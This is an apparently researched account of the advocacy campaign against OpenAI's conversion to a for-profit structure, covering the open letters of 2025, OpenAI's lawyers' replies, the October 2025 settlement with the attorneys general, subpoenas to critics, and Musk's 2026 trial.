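OpenAI hinted at the signers' motives in its reply to the letter. A spokesperson told Fortune's Goldman that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation like other AI companies such as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". After the article was published, the organisers pointed out that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter worked at Anthropic, and Fortune added their correction. Booth printed the same statement in TIME without a correction. The Associated Press reported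 the comparison with Anthropic but left out the clause about employees.

The signed list alone cannot settle the matter, because it gives the former employees' dates at OpenAI but not their later jobs. NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform into for-profit* and Goldman reported that when the twelve former employees offered their brief on 11 April, OpenAI gave Fortune and CNBC a statement containing the same remark. It fitted at least one of the twelve, Markov, who worked at Anthropic. Goldman identified no other Anthropic employee among them, so the plural may have been an exaggeration even then. Twelve days later OpenAI seems to have reused the remark for a different group, which did not include Markov.

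OpenAI's reply would have been weak even if it had been accurate, because the signers objected to OpenAI breaking its own promises, and Anthropic had never been a charity.

The rest of the statement also avoided the main issue, which was the signers' claim that the nonprofit would lose all control of the company. OpenAI said the nonprofit would be "strengthened" and would grow as the business grew, and it referred Goldman to a new commission that would advise on the nonprofit's charitable work. The nonprofit could still lose control of the company while becoming richer and more active.

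### OpenAI's letter of 15 May

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later OpenAI's outside lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, defended the new plan to Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). The response addresses the *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), in which the coalition of California nonprofits asked Bonta to move the charity's assets to independent charities, but it does not mention Not for Private Gain.

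They wrote that OpenAI's "most powerful detractors", many of whom "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters", had sponsored a false narrative to serve their own commercial interests. Musk was the only person they named in that passage. But they also told Bonta that the coalition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors", which extends the suspicion to nonprofits and labour leaders. In *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, Lovely counted nearly twenty mentions of Musk's name in their thirteen pages. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition, complained to Lovely that OpenAI was now implying that the coalition's members worked with Musk.

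The lawyers also objected to the coalition's suggestion that OpenAI's staff backed Altman in 2023 because they had money at stake, calling it an "outrageous claim" with "zero support". There is some support for it, though only from one anonymous source. A former employee who had signed the staff letter for Altman told Lovely that people had millions of dollars at stake in a share sale at the time.

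Not for Private Gain responded to the insinuation anyway, telling Lovely that it was independent of the other groups, that none of its signatories worked for a competitor of OpenAI, and that it had taken no money from competitors, including Musk. The one arguable exception is Mitchell, who works for Hugging Face, an AI company, though one best known for hosting other developers' models.

OpenAI's letter quotes some of the April signers, without naming them, to support its own case. The lawyers used the former employees' brief to show that the 2019 structure had been "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". They did not tell Bonta that the former employees had praised the structure in order to stop OpenAI from dismantling it. Two pages later, the lawyers argued that the same structure was now driving investors away and making it harder to compete for staff. Both claims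 could be true, since the market for AI researchers had changed a lot in six years.

The lawyers partly met the signers' main demand. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. It would also have to consent to any sale of the company or change to its mission. The lawyers accused the coalition of misdescribing OpenAI's plans by writing that the nonprofit would lose all control. Lovely noted that this was the publicly understood plan when the coalition wrote.

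They also gave a fairly direct answer to one of the signers' thirteen questions, about pressure from investors, by confirming that recent investments depended on changes to the structure.

The signers wanted the mission to rank above profit, but the lawyers confirmed that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Other requests got no answer. The lawyers described the profit cap as part of the existing structure without saying whether it would survive. They did not mention the promise to stop competing with a safer project. They said the nonprofit would have "access" to the PBC's technology, but not who would own AGI. The lawyers were not answering the signers' document, so it would be unfair to expect a point-by-point reply, but Bonta had received both documents, and the lawyers said they were writing "to ensure an accurate record".

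They also declined to discuss how far Bonta's authority reached, a central issue for the signers, on the grounds that OpenAI was cooperating with both attorneys general. Whitmer told Lovely he was glad the nonprofit could hire and fire the PBC's directors, but called this "a far cry" from the direct control it already had. He also repeated the April letter's objection that enforcement would pass to shareholders.

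## The later letters and the signers since May 2025

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the April letter became public, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the company. Altman told staff that the decision followed conversations with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. He did not name Not For Private Gain or any signer of its letter. He may have counted some signers as civic leaders, but ten days later OpenAI's lawyers used that phrase when writing about the coalition of California nonprofits that had petitioned Bonta separately.

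### The May letter

A week after the announcement, five people sent the attorneys general another letter. Hedley, Whitmer and Calvin had helped draft the April letter, and Dorff was one of the eleven scholars who signed it. The fifth, Vivian Dong, had not signed in April and worked with Whitmer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

This follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2025), called the revised plan "identical in most respects" to the original. OpenAI still meant to turn its for-profit arm, a limited liability company, into a PBC. The only new element was some form of "control" for the nonprofit, which OpenAI had not explained. The five therefore assumed that the nonprofit would get the powers Delaware law normally gives a controlling shareholder, and compared these with the powers it already had.

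The nonprofit owned the entity that managed the business, so it could direct the company's daily operations. A controlling shareholder usually elects directors and votes on major transactions but does not run the company. The directors the nonprofit elected would have a PBC's duty to balance mission and profit. If they chose profit, the nonprofit could perhaps fire them, but their replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice.

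Whitmer gave an example in an interview recorded the next day, 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*. If OpenAI was about to release a model that appeared unsafe, the nonprofit could stop the release. Under the new plan, the nonprofit might only be able to elect directors and hope that they would.

The five asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI write a duty to put the mission first into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. OpenAI would also have to give the nonprofit enough power to enforce that duty, or set up equally independent oversight. They did not repeat the April letter's request to halt the restructuring, and they left the profit cap and the ownership of AGI out of their argument, while insisting that both still mattered. This was a much narrower request, and OpenAI could have met it while still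 offering investors ordinary shares.

When asked on the Lawfare podcast on 22 May whether the campaign had succeeded, Hedley said it had not (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025, *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*). He pointed out that the Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI might give the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a takeover by Musk. His "cynical, best guess" was that OpenAI had repackaged this idea as a concession, though he said he wanted to be careful about guessing at motives. The newspaper's report shows that the idea was older than the April letter, but it doesn't show why OpenAI adopted it in May.

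He also told the hosts why he had acted. He said he had been at OpenAI while it was still working towards the 2019 structure, and that he and his colleagues had expected pressure from investors and employees to become extraordinary as AGI came closer. OpenAI had designed its safeguards for that moment, he said, and he was surprised that people were not more upset to see it remove them just when they were needed.

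One of the hosts, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, asked why the nonprofit shouldn't sell its control for, say, a trillion dollars and spend the money on making AI go well. Hedley replied that someone had to be able to tell the company to wait two more months and finish its safety tests, even if investors wanted to release the product the following week, and that a foundation with a trillion dollars but no control could not do that. Rozenshtein also doubted that OpenAI's structure mattered much if another company might build AGI first. Hedley thought OpenAI still had a good chance of being first, but his main answer was that its founders had meant it to set an example for other companies.

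The other guest, Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, was less worried. He argued that the legal defaults matter little in a private company, because its owners can write almost any arrangement into its contracts. He also thought the formal structure mattered less than the five supposed, since OpenAI depended on Altman and on investors' money whoever sat on the board. Hedley replied that OpenAI had not promised any unusual terms. The final deal partly supported both of them, since OpenAI did end up with unusual terms, but the attorneys general had to require them.

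### The August letter

The next document, an open letter published on 4 August, had more than 100 signatures, far more than the previous one. The April letter's lead authors published it with the watchdog group The Midas Project and the California coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI. They addressed it to OpenAI instead of the attorneys general.

Encode (2025) summarised in a press release the seven questions the signers asked OpenAI. They concerned the duty to put the mission first, the nonprofit's power, directors' financial conflicts, the profit caps, the commercial use of AGI, the Charter and the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the business. The operating agreement was not public, so outsiders could not fully compare the nonprofit's existing rights with whatever it would get in return. Al-Sibai's *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind* quotes the signers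 as saying that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table".

Hinton, Hart, Lessig and Russell had also signed the April letter. Encode also counted nine former members of OpenAI's team among the signers. *OpenAI sparks trust crisis*, a machine-translated report reposted on the forum NamePros, names them as Aaronson, Adler, Hedley, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Sastry, Rosie Campbell and Helen Toner. The repost is not a strong source and garbles some job titles, but its total matches Encode's, and Al-Sibai separately mentions Hilton and Toner.

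If the nine names are right, seven of the ten former employees who signed in April signed again, and Lowe, Stiennon and Tondwalkar did not. Campbell was new to the letters but had joined the amicus brief in Musk's case. Counting the four other returning signers, at least 11 of the 35 people on the April letter signed again. The number may be higher, because the press release and the repost name only a fraction of the signers.

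The most significant addition was Toner, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023 and personally used the power that the campaign wanted to protect when working to remove Altman in November 2023. Toner knew better than almost anyone else on the list how hard it was to make such a decision last, though some readers might discount the signature because of that history with Altman.

Most of the other new signers who got attention came from outside OpenAI, including the AI researcher Gary Marcus, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and the actor Stephen Fry, whose presence puzzled Al-Sibai. Encode also counted more than 50 professors and dozens of nonprofits among the signers. According to the repost, the four Nobel laureates who signed were Hinton, Hart and the physicists Giorgio Parisi and Sheldon Glashow. If so, Stiglitz, the third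 laureate on the April letter, did not sign this one.

The August signers committed to less than the April signers. Someone could ask OpenAI to explain its plans without believing that the attorneys general should block them. The longer list therefore shows wide support for transparency, but it does not show that more than 100 people adopted the April letter's position.

### The November statement

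OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions and agreed not to object. The following month, Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin wrote in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a "substantial improvement" on the original plan. The table, based on their comparison, shows what happened to the main safeguards.

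| Safeguard | OpenAI's plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | No | Only in decisions on safety and security |
| Nonprofit controls the company | No | It appoints directors, can remove them, and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Most directors are independent | No requirement | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project | Not by default | Yes, as part of the Charter |
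| Nonprofit receives profits above the cap | No | No, but it holds 26% of the shares and may receive more |

The four thought the most important change was the nonprofit's power over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. This largely addresses the example Whitmer gave in May. The attorneys general can also act if the nonprofit's directors neglect the mission when they use these powers.

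But most of the same people sit on both boards. When the four wrote, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board, where they must weigh shareholders' interests except on safety and security matters. If they put the company first in both roles, the nonprofit's right to appoint and remove PBC directors would have little effect. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

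The four were also disappointed that the new agreement with Microsoft no longer excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The exclusion had left open the possibility that OpenAI would never sell AGI. The four were pleased that OpenAI had readopted the Charter, but noted that the Charter's promise to help a safer project was missing from the certificate of incorporation and so did not legally bind the PBC.

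Their view of the money was mixed. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion. The nonprofit will get more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. The four worried that this would give the nonprofit, whose committee can stop a release, a reason to favour speed over caution. They could not tell whether the stake made up for the lost profits above the cap, because OpenAI had not disclosed the number of extra shares or the details of the old caps.

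Whitmer assessed the deal on 4 November in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*. He thought it was clearly better than the December plan, harder to praise compared with the structure it replaced, and bad compared with what OpenAI should have been. He was especially concerned that the safety committee consisted of four part-time directors, who would struggle to oversee such a large company without their own staff.

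Whitmer believed that outside pressure had helped, but admitted that nobody would ever really know how much. The attorneys general's agreement with OpenAI used the word "primacy", a nonstandard term that the campaign had also used. This is thin evidence of the campaign's influence, and Whitmer stressed that Jennings had been watching OpenAI before the campaign began.

Hinton did not sign the November statement, and neither did 31 of the other 34 people or either of the two organisations on the April letter. The statement's four authors thanked everyone who had signed in April but did not claim to speak for them. "Substantial improvement" is therefore the judgement of Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin, and can't be attributed to Hinton, Stiglitz or the former employees as a group.

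Fourteen of the 35 people on the April letter are known to have signed at least one of the three later documents:

| April signers | May letter | August letter | November statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedley | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calvin, Whitmer | Yes | Organisers, not named as signers | Yes |
| Dorff | Yes | Not named as a signer | No |
| Hart, Hinton, Lessig, Russell | No | Yes | No |
| Aaronson, Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Sastry | No | Yes | No |

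The four also listed five things to watch over the following year. They wanted directors to take their separate duties to the nonprofit and the company seriously, and the safety committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. They wanted the nonprofit to have a qualified chief executive independent of the company, which ruled out Altman. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to ensure that a second nonprofit director did not also sit on the PBC's board, and the four hoped for someone new who understood AI safety. They also asked OpenAI to publish more, including the terms of the extra shares and the document that defines the safety committee's powers.

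### The subpoenas

In Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI had subpoenaed the organisations of Calvin, Whitmer and Dong, three of the four people behind the November statement. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a news article reposted online, reports that at least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas. Its list includes Encode, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the San Francisco Foundation, which signed the August letter.

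Calvin received two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy had knocked on the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He kept quiet until October because he did not want to distract from SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported and that the governor had signed by then.

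OpenAI wanted documents about any part Musk had in founding Encode, and any communications Encode had had with Musk or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said he had received a nearly identical subpoena. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the subpoena to Johnston demanded all of his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, other advocacy groups and former OpenAI employees.

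Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the dispute with Musk. He said OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin and using a sheriff to serve a subpoena was normal. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on aligning the bill with other standards.

OpenAI had some grounds for asking Encode about Musk, because Encode had offered a brief supporting his request for an injunction. The Midas Project's contacts with journalists and lawmakers are much less connected to the lawsuit. The request for communications with former employees is also troubling, since it could discourage the people best placed to describe OpenAI's promises from talking to critics. Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation. They could well have intimidated OpenAI's critics even if its lawyers only wanted to find out whether Musk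 was paying them.

### Russell at Musk's trial

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Russell, who had signed both the April and August letters, testified on 4 May as Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). Musk's lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported.

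On 30 April the judge told the lawyers that Russell, their AI expert, could not discuss extinction or catastrophe scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She had also warned them not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, SecurityWeek reported. Russell still described a range of dangers to the jury and said that the "winner-take-all" struggle for power over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

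eWeek's report noted that this did not answer the main legal question in the case. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of breaking promises to keep it a nonprofit, and an expert on AI can explain why such promises might matter but not whether anyone broke them. Russell's fee is a reason to treat his testimony with some caution, although he had made similar warnings for years and had signed the April letter long before the trial. Appearing as a paid expert also does not mean that he endorsed everything Musk claimed.

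The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The attorneys general were not relying on his case, so their agreements with OpenAI did not depend on the verdict.

Not For Private Gain was still following OpenAI in September 2026, when it posted an update on the restructuring. The update noted that the profit cap was gone. This does not show that OpenAI broke its agreements with the attorneys general, because they had accepted a deal without the cap.
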